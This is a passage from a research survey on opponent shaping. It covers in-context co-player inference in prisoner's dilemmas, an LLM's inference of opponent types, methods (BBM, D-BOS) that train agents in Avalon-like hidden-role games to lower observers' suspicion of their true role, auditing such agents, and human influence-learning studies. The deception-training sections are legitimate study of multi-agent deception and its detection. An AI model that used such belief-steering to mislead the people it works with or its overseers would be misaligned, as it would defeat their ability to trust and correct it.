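M-FOS and ShapeLLM strictly separate an opponent that updates after each episode from a shaper that updates only after many. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this separation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, small recurrent networks that keep a memory of all earlier rounds in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Because this memory affects its later moves, a network can adapt to its opponent during the game without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the parameters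 between games.

Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies, each with a one-round memory and five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent it was facing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Agents defected if they trained only with other learners, or if they were told at the start of each game who their opponent was.

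It seems odd that agents should cooperate only if they do not know who they are playing. Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. An agent that meets many unknown strategies learns to identify its opponent and move towards the best response during the game. They confirmed this by pitting a trained agent against particular fixed strategies.
2. An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted, for the same reason as a naive learner. They froze the agent from the first step and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to take the larger share.
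3. When two such extortioners train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

Two extortioners with a factor of 3 both end up with the payoff for mutual defection when their strategies never change. The third step is consistent with this result because it involves players that learn. A player facing a fixed extortioner gains by cooperating more. If both players are extortioners and both are learning, each has that incentive, and they can both move away from mutual defection. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so an extortioner has no adaptation to exploit and this process never starts.

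Weis and colleagues used two learning methods, which gave different results in the second step. Their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains the network to predict the next observations, actions and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. Its extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. This was more than its victim earned, but slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With A2C, a standard method without a predictive model, the extortioner earned about 1.25. However, pairs of A2C extortioners sometimes fell back into mutual defection after they had begun to cooperate.

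Predictive Policy Improvement explicitly forecasts what will happen next, including the other player's moves. A2C has no component for this, and any information it has about its opponent is somewhere in its memory. Both methods reached cooperation with the mixed opponents, so an explicit forecast is not essential. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they learn in context and train on diverse material, but the paper's evidence comes from small networks in one game.

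Lee and colleagues went back to learning between games but changed what the shaper learns. Their method, DUOS, searches for an update rule like the one Foerster and colleagues derived by hand for LOLA. After each match, a network takes the agent's own record of play and payoffs as input and outputs changes to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. Once trained, the network has no access to the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards, although its input includes an estimate, based on the opponent's moves, of how often the opponent cooperates in each situation. DUOS had the best average score in a tournament over five games, and Lee and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with opponent shaping.

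DUOS also came first when playing against copies of itself, but this is less impressive because its training partly built in cooperation between copies. When DUOS agents played each other during training, each was rewarded with the average of their two scores, whereas M-FOS agents were rewarded only for their own scores.

None of these experiments examined what the network represents about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) did so for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it moves. The model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, without being told which one it faced. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the kind of opponent it was facing and one about its next move, and recorded the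 probability it gave each answer.

The model's answer about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the answer reached its final value about 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the move did so at 98%. Changes in the answer also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. This suggests that the model infers its opponent's type and then uses it to choose a move, though the multiple-choice question may have prompted some of that inference by listing the possible types.

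The model did not always need to identify its opponent's strategy to play well. Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 0.87, because defecting is a safe choice when one is unsure. Judging the model only by its moves would therefore have overstated how well it understood this opponent.

The model had more trouble with tit-for-tat. As mutual defections built up in its ten-round record of the game, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and defected in return. In nearly 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Tit-for-tat was only copying the model's moves, so the model had formed a false belief from evidence that its own behaviour had produced. A shaper that understood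 this could deliberately produce such evidence.

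## Steering what another agent believes

Players in hidden-role games deliberately mislead each other, and researchers have trained agents to do the same. These agents estimate what other players believe about them and learn to act in ways that change those beliefs.

### Games in which players hide their roles

Hidden-role games secretly divide the players into two teams, only one of which knows who is on which side (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, *Hidden-Role Games*, 2023). The best-known examples are Mafia (also called Werewolf) and The Resistance, whose most popular version is Avalon.

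*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes five-player Avalon, in which three players belong to the resistance and two are spies who know each other's identity. In each round, one player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal in public. If a majority approves, the team members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds or fails. Resistance members have to choose success, but a single spy can make it fail. Everyone then learns how many team members chose failure, but not which ones. The resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failures or five rejected proposals in a row. The full game also has special roles, such as Merlin, a resistance member who knows who the spies are.

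Every proposal and vote is therefore evidence about someone's role. Serrino and colleagues built an agent, DeepRole, that keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, much as the Bayesian Reciprocator updates its beliefs about motives. It also uses logic to handle secret actions, for example by ruling out, when a mission fails, every assignment in which all the team members belong to the resistance. DeepRole outperformed human players both as a teammate and as an opponent.

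DeepRole uses these beliefs to reduce its own uncertainty. A spy facing such a player would want to influence the beliefs instead.

### A reward for hiding one's role

In 2021, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser proposed Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), a method for steering what another agent believes. A BBM agent gets a bonus whenever its action makes another player less confident of the agent's true role. Sane and colleagues describe BBM as the closest predecessor of their own method.

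To calculate the bonus, the agent has to work out how its action looks to the observer, which depends on what the observer thinks the agent could see. Suppose a player walks past an injured teammate without helping. This is suspicious if the observer thinks the player saw the teammate, but not if the observer thinks a wall blocked the player's view. BBM therefore estimates what the observer thinks the agent could see (written $\hat h$ below), which is a form of second-order theory of mind.

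If $z^*$ is the agent's true role and $b^z$ is the probability that the observer gives to role $z$, the bonus for action $a$ is

$$r_{\text{int}} = -\log \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{z^*}(a \mid \hat h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid \hat h)\, b^z}$$

The numerator is the probability that a player in the agent's true role would take this action. The denominator is how likely the observer thought the action was, averaged over the possible roles. Multiplying the observer's old belief in the true role by $\rho$, called the Bayes factor, gives the new belief. If $\rho$ is above 1, the action has strengthened the observer's belief in the true role, and the bonus is negative.

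A resistance member observing a game of Avalon knows that two of the other four players are spies, so each of the four is initially a spy with probability 0.5. Suppose a spy would approve a certain proposal with probability 0.8 and a resistance member with probability 0.4. The observer then expects approval with probability 0.6. If the agent is a spy and approves, $\rho$ is $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$, the observer's suspicion rises to 0.67, and the bonus is −0.29. If the agent instead rejects the proposal, $\rho$ is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, suspicion falls to 0.25, and the bonus is 0.69.

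It might seem that the spy should always reject. But the observer in this calculation knows how spies play, so if spies rejected more often, rejecting would become more suspicious. Averaged over the actions that the agent's policy actually produces, the bonus is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \rho] = -D_{KL}\left[\, \pi_{z^*} \,\Big\|\, \sum_z b^z \pi_z \right]$$

This can never be above zero. It is −0.09 for the spy in the example, and it would reach zero only if the spy approved as often as a resistance member does. So a BBM agent can at best avoid revealing its role to an observer who knows its policy. It can mislead an observer on average only if the observer is wrong about how spies play. The formula is much like the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues with the sign reversed, since a BBM agent earns more when its actions do not depend on its role.

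Sane and colleagues object that BBM evaluates one action at a time and rewards concealment whether or not it helps the agent win. A spy in Avalon usually has to sabotage missions to win, even though only spies do this and it can reveal their role.

### Learning which beliefs are worth producing

Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS) has no reward for deception. The agent learns from experience which of other agents' beliefs are associated with high returns, and adjusts its policy to produce those beliefs.

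D-BOS starts by rewriting Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the old belief in each role by the probability of the action under that role, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

$$b_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\ell_t + \log b_t), \qquad \ell_t^z = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, z)$$

The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each entry and divides each result by their sum. The table shows this calculation for the spy who approved the proposal.

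| Role | Log-probability of approving | Log of old belief | Sum | $e$ to that power | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Resistance | −0.92 | −0.69 | −1.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

This form gives the same new belief as before, but has a simpler derivative. The derivative of the belief in "spy" with respect to the spy's log-probability of approving is $b(1-b)$, which here is $0.67 \times 0.33 = 0.22$. If the spy's probability of approving fell from 0.80 to 0.72, its logarithm would fall by about 0.1, and the belief in "spy" of an observer who saw it approve would be about 0.02 lower.

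The agent also needs to estimate whether less suspicion would help it. A second network, the belief critic $V_\phi(o, B)$, learns to predict the return from the agent's observation $o$ and a table $B$ of estimated beliefs, with one row for each observer. The critic will assign a high value to being trusted if spies tend to win when the resistance trusts them, and to being recognised if an agent does better when its allies recognise it.

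D-BOS combines the two parts. After a batch of play, it goes through every stretch of $k$ steps, applies $k$ belief updates in a row and evaluates the critic at the end:

$$L^k = -V_\phi(o_{t+k}, B_{t+k})$$

The gradient of this loss measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the final beliefs and therefore their value. The agent learns with PPO from the game's ordinary rewards, and D-BOS adds this gradient to PPO's updates as a correction.

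The correction takes the recorded actions as given and measures only how they would have looked under a slightly different policy. If the critic favours low suspicion, the correction makes whichever action the spy took less likely, because a move that spies rarely make looks more innocent. This is the desired effect when the spy approves, but it also happens when the spy rejects. Over many games the two effects partly cancel, so the spy has to learn which action is less revealing mainly from PPO, through the rewards that follow.

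### Estimating what the observer sees

The likelihoods in the belief update depend on an observation $o_t$, which D-BOS can supply in two ways. In canonical mode, the agent uses its own observation for every observer, and so assumes that they all see what it sees. In estimated mode, a separate network predicts what each observer sees.

Sane and colleagues describe the predicted view as what the observer believes the agent can see, which would be second-order theory of mind, as in BBM. But according to their appendix, they trained the network to predict the observer's own observation, which is a simpler task. In the Sally-Anne story, it corresponds to working out what Sally can see, not what Sally thinks Anne can see.

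Both modes also benefit from having all players share one policy network, which takes the player's role as an input, so the shaper can use it to work out exactly how a spy or a resistance member would act. SOM had to assume that other players resembled the agent, which is true here by design.

### One theorem for LOLA and belief shaping

Sane and colleagues prove a general result that covers both their method and LOLA. Let $\eta$ be the opponent state, meaning whatever changes inside the other agent and determines its behaviour. It changes according to some rule $U$, which depends on the shaper's parameters $\theta^1$ and on what the opponent observes, $\xi$:

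$$\eta_{t+1} = U(\eta_t, \theta^1, \xi_t)$$

If $U$ is differentiable, the gradient of the shaper's objective $J$ has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta^1} + \left(\nabla_{\theta^1} \eta_t\right)^\top \nabla_{\eta_t} J$$

The first term is the direct effect of the shaper's policy, and the second is the shaping term, the effect that passes through the opponent's state. The proof follows from the chain rule. LOLA is the case where $\eta$ is the opponent's parameters and $U$ is a naive gradient step. In D-BOS, $\eta$ is the observer's belief and $U$ is Bayes' rule.

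The choice of opponent state affects how much computation is needed. LOLA's $U$ already contains a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, while differentiating Bayes' rule requires only first derivatives. A belief about two roles is also a single number, whereas a neural network has thousands of parameters or more. The theorem does not require the state to be mental, so a thermostat's temperature reading would qualify, since a person can change it and it determines what the thermostat does.

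A LOLA agent tries to change the opponent's policy, while a D-BOS agent tries to change a belief that the policy responds to. D-BOS assumes that the opponent's response to each suspected role does not depend on the shaper's parameters. This is reasonable within a single game, but the observers also learn during training, and how they treat a suspected spy will come to depend on how spies have been playing. D-BOS has no term for this, so, like PPO, it does not account for the observers' learning.

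### How errors grow with look-ahead

A larger $k$ lets D-BOS take account of beliefs that form gradually, but each step adds some error because the agent can only estimate what the observer sees. Sane and colleagues calculate that if each log-likelihood is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated belief after $k$ steps differs from an ideal Bayesian observer's by at most $2k\varepsilon$, summed over all roles. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.1 after one step and 0.5 after five. With two roles, a total of 0.5 means the estimated suspicion could be wrong by 0.25.

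The limit on the error in the gradient grows faster. It is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{b_{\min}^2}\left(k\,\varepsilon\, G + L\,\delta\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the estimated view, $G$ and $L$ are constants that depend on the policy network, and $b_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the belief gives to any role. The part that contains $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by 25 when $k$ goes from one to five. The whole expression is multiplied by 100 when $b_{\min}$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the gradient is least reliable when the observer is almost certain. To limit this problem, the researchers sometimes mix the estimated belief with a uniform one, and their implementation can also skip stretches where the belief is nearly settled.

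These are worst-case limits, so they do not show how large the errors are in practice. They also cover only errors in estimating the observer's view, not the possibility that the observer doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS in three games. Their version of Avalon has two spies and three resistance members but no Merlin, and D-BOS trains one of the spies. In Rescue-the-General, six agents move around a large map, and a red agent tries to kill a general before the blue team rescues him. Their Coin Game has three blue observers and one red shaper, randomly selfish or altruistic in each game. The table shows win rates for the first two games and the shaper's return for the third, with standard errors.

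| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$ | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
| D-BOS, $k=3$ | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
| D-BOS, $k=5$ | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$, estimated mode | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
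| D-BOS, $k=3$, estimated mode | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

The only clear success is estimated mode in Avalon, where the three training runs with $k=1$ reached 0.49, 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the best PPO run. In Rescue-the-General, the best D-BOS average is twice PPO's, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of the D-BOS average alone. The same is true in the Coin Game, where the shorter look-aheads did no better than PPO. Sane and colleagues attribute the weak Coin Game results to roles that change every game and to movement that reveals little about those roles.

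They also write that the Avalon results prove that multi-step belief planning is necessary. The table does not support this, since the best result came from looking one step ahead. Performance dropped sharply at $k=5$ in Rescue-the-General but hardly changed in Avalon, although the error bound might lead one to expect it to fall as $k$ grows.

The advantage of estimated mode could be due to modelling each observer separately, as they suggest, or more simply to keeping a spy's private information out of the policy network. A spy's own observation in Avalon shows that it is a spy and, in the standard version, who its partner is. In canonical mode, the agent feeds this observation into the policy network even when it calculates what a resistance member would do, although no resistance member ever receives such an observation. Predicting the observer's view removes that information. Running canonical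 mode without the private information would test whether this explains the advantage.

BBM did worse than PPO on average in all three games. Sane and colleagues think its agents were so unnaturally cautious that observers saw through them. But BBM also penalises sabotage, so its spies may have stayed hidden but lost as a result. The Avalon average is also not very stable, as one BBM run reached 0.44 and the other two about 0.15.

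Carminati and colleagues computed that in five-player Avalon without special roles, even the best resistance strategy wins only 30% of games against perfect spies. Their rules differ slightly and allow private messages, but spies should apparently be able to win about 70%. The PPO spies won only half that often. With such a weak baseline, spies could improve a lot for reasons unrelated to beliefs, and even the best D-BOS spies were still some way below 70%.

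All the players in these experiments trained together, so the spies may have learned the habits of particular resistance players. Sane and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the spies' strategies would work against unfamiliar opponents.

The D-BOS experiments did not include a comparison with LOLA, M-FOS or Advantage Alignment, which the researchers considered too computationally demanding for visually complex games. That reason is less convincing for Avalon, where the input is a list of 128 numbers and training usually finished overnight. It is also less convincing for Advantage Alignment, which does not need second derivatives. Without that comparison, we cannot say whether shaping beliefs works better than shaping parameters or values.

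### Does the observer hold the belief?

In D-BOS, the shaper tries to change its own estimate of an observer's belief. The observers in these games are neural networks, and Sane and colleagues say that an observer need not follow Bayes' rule. A higher win rate does not show that any observer became less suspicious, because the same actions might have helped for another reason.

The estimate may also include evidence that observers do not have. The published training loop updates the belief after every action the shaper takes, but players in Avalon choose secretly whether a mission fails. DeepRole handles these secret actions by reasoning from the result. The D-BOS appendix mentions weights for what each observer can see, which might solve the problem, but the loop has no step for it.

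Real observers might also respond to deception by doubting that their list of possible roles is complete, which Bayes' rule over a fixed list does not allow. Suppose a player does something that a spy would do 1% of the time and a resistance member 2% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, an observer who started at 50% becomes 67% confident that the player belongs to the resistance, although the action is unlikely for either role. *$\aleph$-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes a defence based on this kind of doubt, in which an agent compares an opponent's behaviour with its model's predictions and becomes suspicious if they don't match. In the paper's example, a parasite that looks like an ant enters a colony to steal food. The guards could notice that it eats instead of working, even if they cannot understand the trick.

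Sane and colleagues also claim that shaping beliefs makes an agent easier to audit. An auditor can vary the observers' beliefs, see how the critic's value changes, and learn what the agent is trying to make them believe. For example, if the value falls steadily as suspicion rises, the agent has an incentive to hide its role. This is an advantage over LOLA, whose shaping term refers to thousands of parameters with no obvious meaning.

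An agent's explicit beliefs do not necessarily explain its actions, however. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, gave language models playing nine-player Werewolf a table of probabilities for the other players' roles. The good side won 39% of games with these tables and 20.5% without them, yet the models' actions agreed with the tables only about 21% of the time. The good side also benefited more when only the werewolves had the tables than when only the good side had them. Gao and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to the content of the beliefs.

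In D-BOS, the connection between belief and action is stronger in one way, because the critic's gradient directly changes the policy during training. But the policy network takes only the agent's observation and role as inputs, not the estimated beliefs, so a trained D-BOS spy can play without calculating what anyone believes. An auditor who examined the critic would learn which beliefs the training favoured, but would still have to watch the spy play to find out whether it deceives anyone.

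## How people track their influence on another player's learning

Since people have no policy network to inspect, researchers fit several models to a player's choices and see which predicts them best. In some competitive games the best model is influence learning, in which a player tracks how her own choices change what the other player will do. Influence learning is closely related to opponent shaping, and neuroscientists class it as theory of mind, which they usually call "mentalising".

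In *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008) tested the model on pairs of people, scanning one member of each pair. Hampton's doctoral thesis, *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain* (2007), gives the equations and an earlier version of the study. *The social brain* (Frith and Frith, 2010) describes influence learning as a way to represent what a partner expects one to do, which is second-order theory of mind. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* (Philippe, Janet and colleagues, 2024) sorts models of play by whether they involve mentalising. Its table counts reinforcement learning with an influence term as mentalising, but not ordinary reinforcement learning.

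### The inspection game

One player, the employee, chooses to work or shirk. The other, the employer, chooses at the same time whether to inspect. The table shows their payoffs in cents, with the employee's first.

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | 50, 0 | 0, 100 |
| **Employee shirks** | 0, 25 | 50, 0 |

Only one player wins each round, so anyone whose choices are predictable will lose to an opponent who notices.

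Hampton compared three models of how people play. A reinforcement learner repeats choices that were recently rewarded and ignores the opponent. A "fictitious play" learner predicts the opponent's next choice from their past choices and picks the best reply. An influence learner also accounts for how the opponent will react to her own last choice. For example, if an employee has just worked, her employer will expect more work and have less reason to inspect, so it is a good time to shirk.

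### The influence-learning update

Let $q$ be the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer will not inspect. In fictitious play, she moves it a little towards what he has just done:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta_1 (Q - q)$$

$Q$ is 1 if he did not inspect and 0 if he did, and $\eta_1$ is her learning rate. Influence learning adds a second term:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta_1 (Q - q) + 5\,\eta_2\,\beta\, q(1-q)\,(P - \tilde p)$$

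$P$ is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked, and $\tilde p$ is the probability she thinks he gave to her working. The difference $P - \tilde p$ is her estimate of how much her choice surprised him. The weight $\eta_2$ reflects how fast he learns, and $\beta$ reflects how consistently players choose the better option. The factor $q(1-q)$ makes the term small when his choice is nearly certain. The 5 comes from his payoffs. In units of 25 cents, not inspecting earns him $5p - 1$ more than inspecting on average if she works with probability $p$. In the employer's version of the update, the coefficient is −4. It is negative because an employee who expects less inspection works less.

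She cannot observe $\tilde p$, so she works backwards from $q$. An employer who leaves her alone with probability $q$ must expect her to work with probability

$$\tilde p = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{5\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose that both learning rates are 0.2, $\beta$ is 1, and $q$ starts at 0.5. The formula gives $\tilde p = 0.2$.

In the first round she works and he inspects, so she wins 50 cents. The inspection lowers her estimate by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. But her working surprised him, which raises her estimate by $5 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. Her new estimate is 0.6, so shirking now looks better than working.

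In the second round she shirks and he does not inspect, so she wins again. The first term adds $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. By now $\tilde p$ is 0.28, so he mostly expected her to shirk, and the influence term subtracts only 0.07. Her estimate ends at 0.61.

The table compares her with a fictitious player who sees the same two rounds. The chance of working is $1/(1+e^{-\beta(2-4q)})$.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
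|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious play:** estimated chance of no inspection | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| **Fictitious play:** chance of working next | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| **Influence learning:** estimated chance of no inspection | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| **Influence learning:** chance of working next | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

After the first round, a fictitious player leans towards repeating the choice that won, as a reinforcement learner would, while the influence learner leans towards switching. The influence learner would then work with probability 0.40 but thinks the employer expects a probability of 0.28. The model can therefore represent an opponent who is mistaken about the learner.

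### How close this comes to LOLA

Hampton and Foerster and colleagues both used a first-order Taylor expansion over one small learning step by the opponent, Hampton to derive the influence term and Foerster and colleagues to derive LOLA's shaping term. Both terms multiply the opponent's learning rate by the effect of one's own behaviour on that step, and both require the opponent's payoffs. They also assume an opponent less sophisticated than oneself, which is a naive learner for LOLA and a fictitious player for the influence learner.

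A LOLA agent differentiates its own return through the opponent's learning step and changes its policy to steer that step in its own favour. An influence learner, by contrast, uses the influence term only to correct her forecast of the opponent's next action. She accounts for how her last choice has already changed the opponent, then picks the action with the highest expected reward in the next round.

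In the opening round of the example, $q$ is 0.5, so working and shirking pay the same on average and she chooses at random. Ignoring what she learns from the employer's own move, working would raise the chance of no inspection to 0.7, and shirking would then be worth 35 cents in the next round. If she shirked first, the chance would fall to 0.45 and her best option in the next round would be worth 27.5 cents. A shaper would therefore work first. Influence learning has no term for a move's effect on the next round's reward, so in this respect it is closer to MBOM than to LOLA. Hampton left open how people might use their knowledge of influence to get larger rewards later, for example by teaching an opponent or building a reputation.

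### What the scanner recorded

Sixteen pairs took part in Hampton's study, and he discarded one because the players had colluded. To compare the models fairly, he fitted them to each person's first 70 choices and tested them on the last 30. Influence learning predicted these best, with an average log-likelihood of −0.674 per choice, compared with −0.685 for fictitious play and −0.687 for reinforcement learning. Guessing would score −0.693. These scores mean that influence learning typically gave a probability of 51.0% to the choice a person made, while the other two gave 50.4% and 50.3%.

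The advantage was statistically reliable but very small. No model could do much better if people were playing well, because good play in this game is hard to predict. Still, such a small advantage means that behaviour alone is weak evidence about what players were thinking.

Functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, also supported the influence model. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, rose with the reward that the influence model expected from the chosen action. The rewards expected by the reinforcement-learning model did not correlate significantly with activity anywhere in the brain. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, correlated with the size of the influence update.

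The most informative comparison was between rounds in which players switched actions and rounds in which they repeated them. On average, the influence model assigns a higher expected reward to switching than to staying, while the other two models assign a lower one. Medial prefrontal activity was higher when employees switched, as the influence model predicts. The effort of switching alone is unlikely to explain this, since the difference was significantly smaller in employers.

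Activity in the two regions also became more correlated when players' success surprised them. In a Caltech announcement, O'Doherty took this to mean that the superior temporal sulcus sends the prefrontal region a signal to refine its expectations, but a correlation cannot show which region drives the other.

Both regions belong to a network that neuroscientists associate with mentalising. *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* describes a "striking overlap" between brain activity during false-belief tasks and during economic games. Some of the overlap in Hampton's study came from the method, because he tested several of the main results within small spheres around sites that earlier mentalising studies had identified. Activity in such a region also does not establish that someone is mentalising. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes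 experiments in which medial prefrontal activity was higher when people believed their partner was human, although the partner played identically in both conditions.

### Disrupting the temporoparietal junction

Imaging can show that a region is active during influence learning but not that influence learning depends on it. In *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior*, Hill and colleagues (2017) tested for this dependence by using magnetic pulses to make the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, temporarily less excitable. This reduced both the behavioural and neural signs of mentalising in the inspection game, which is good evidence that the region contributes to whatever the influence term measures.

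*Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* (Ogawa and Kameda, 2019) gives a different account of what each brain region does. Ogawa and Kameda scanned 30 students playing a similar game. Each student played 48 rounds against each of three opponents: a human, a program with fixed probabilities, and a program that learned to predict the student's choices from the last six rounds. The students knew which opponent they were facing. The researchers located each student's temporoparietal junction with a false-belief task, which compared stories about people with outdated beliefs to stories about outdated objects such as photographs.

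The students played similarly against the human and the learning program, but very differently against the fixed program. Activity on the left side was related to their choices against the two opponents that learned. The right side was more active when they played the human than when they played either program. Ogawa and Kameda concluded that the left side is involved in second-order inference and the right side in perceiving a human agent.

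That is hard to reconcile with the stimulation result, unless people do less influence learning when an opponent seems less human. But Ogawa and Kameda inferred second-order reasoning from how similarly people played in the two conditions with a learning opponent, rather than by fitting an influence model. People might also have played alike in those conditions because both opponents' behaviour kept changing.

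Their learning program was a single artificial neuron with 19 inputs, and the students knew it was a computer. People may therefore respond to another player's learning in much the same way whether or not they think that player has a mind.

### Influence learning after prefrontal damage

If the medial prefrontal cortex is necessary for influence learning, people with damage there should do less of it. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) tested 33 people with such damage, 16 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 73 healthy controls. Everyone played 150 rounds as the employee. They believed the employer was another participant, but it was an algorithm that combined fictitious play with influence learning.

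The people with prefrontal damage earned as much as the others. The weight of the influence term, which corresponds to $\eta_2$, was also about the same in all three groups. In a Bayesian analysis, these data were about nine times as probable with no group difference as with one. The result held for the 17 patients whose damage extended to both sides of the brain, so an intact opposite side is unlikely to explain it.

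The patients with prefrontal damage took longer to choose. Hsieh and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. In the fitted model, the delay came from a higher threshold, meaning more caution, rather than from slower perception or movement. The threshold was clearly higher than that of the healthy controls, but the comparison with the other patients was inconclusive.

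Medial prefrontal activity therefore seems to accompany influence learning in healthy people without being necessary for it. Other regions may have taken over its role, since every injury was at least two years old. Most of the lesions were also small, with an average volume of 2.3 cubic centimetres in the prefrontal group. Only three patients had damage to the temporoparietal junction, so the study provides little evidence about that region.

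The preserved influence weight is evidence about mentalising only if it measures mentalising. Hsieh and colleagues compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The average score per person was 306.28 for influence learning and 307.42 for reinforcement learning. A gap of about one point is too small to show which rule a given person was following, although it can be informative across 122 people. People with a higher influence weight earned more, with a correlation of 0.52, but the researchers had designed the algorithm so that influence learning would increase earnings.

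Participants also rated how often they had used various strategies. The patients with prefrontal damage rated "I tried to influence my opponent's choice" significantly above the midpoint of the scale. Trying to influence an opponent is closer to shaping than anything in the fitted model, which only tracks influence. But a rating given after the game does not show that the patients chose moves for their later effects.

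### Other models and simpler rules

The best-fitting model of mentalising depends on the game. Philippe and colleagues had 31 people play a card game against an algorithm that switched unannounced between helping them and competing with them. The best-fitting model combined two influence learners, one assuming a cooperative partner and the other a competitive one, and gave more weight to whichever seemed more reliable at the time. It fit better than reinforcement learning and models that represent the opponent's reasoning by Bayesian inference.

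*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* by Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) found that influence learning predicted people's choices less well than a new model called CHASE. In the study, 553 people played versions of rock-paper-scissors across nine substudies. If Sally has just played paper, Anne might play scissors because she expects Sally to repeat her move. Sally might foresee this and play rock. Each further step is a higher level of reasoning. CHASE estimates which level the opponent is using and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule after every move. It also predicted choices better than reinforcement learning and fictitious play, and it outperformed all three models whether the opponents were human or artificial.

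About 80% of people adapted successfully to all three levels of reasoning they faced when playing artificial opponents that kept to one level for 40 rounds at a time. Buergi and colleagues also found a pattern of brain activity that predicted how much people revised their estimate of the opponent's level. The pattern also predicted these revisions in a second group without retraining, which is stronger evidence than a correlation within one sample. But the CHASE model calculates the revisions from people's choices, so the pattern supports the label "mentalisation" only if the model accurately describes mentalisation.

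Someone could also produce choices that fit the influence model without thinking about the opponent. The influence term raises the employee's estimate after she works and lowers it after she shirks, so it always pushes her to switch actions. A person who merely dislikes repeating herself has the same tendency, and people commonly switch too often when they try to produce random sequences. Neither of the other models in Hampton's comparison includes such a habit, so the influence model might have fit best simply because it was the only one that could reproduce it.

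Hsieh and colleagues treat alternation as a marker of theory of mind. They tested a simpler rule that uses only the two players' last choices, and it fitted worst of their four models. This is evidence against a habit based only on the last round, but a person could also avoid repeating herself without theory of mind, by keeping a rough tally of her recent choices.

A habit of this kind should not depend on who the opponent is, yet Ogawa and Kameda's students changed their play when they knew that the opponent could not learn. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) changed only what people believed. All participants played against artificial agents that modelled their opponents' beliefs, but some thought they were playing other people and the rest thought they were gambling. The first group beat the sophisticated agents, while the second lost to them. A fixed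 habit would have done equally well in both groups. Believing there was another player must have changed how people chose, perhaps because they reasoned about what that player expected or because they paid closer attention to the pattern of moves.

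## Whether predicting or steering a learner is modelling a mind

Whether LOLA or M-FOS models a mind depends partly on what theory of mind is for. Neuroscientists call influence learning mentalising because the player tracks what her opponent expects. LOLA does a similar calculation on an opponent's parameters, and M-FOS exploits naive learners without that calculation.

### Harold and the food truck

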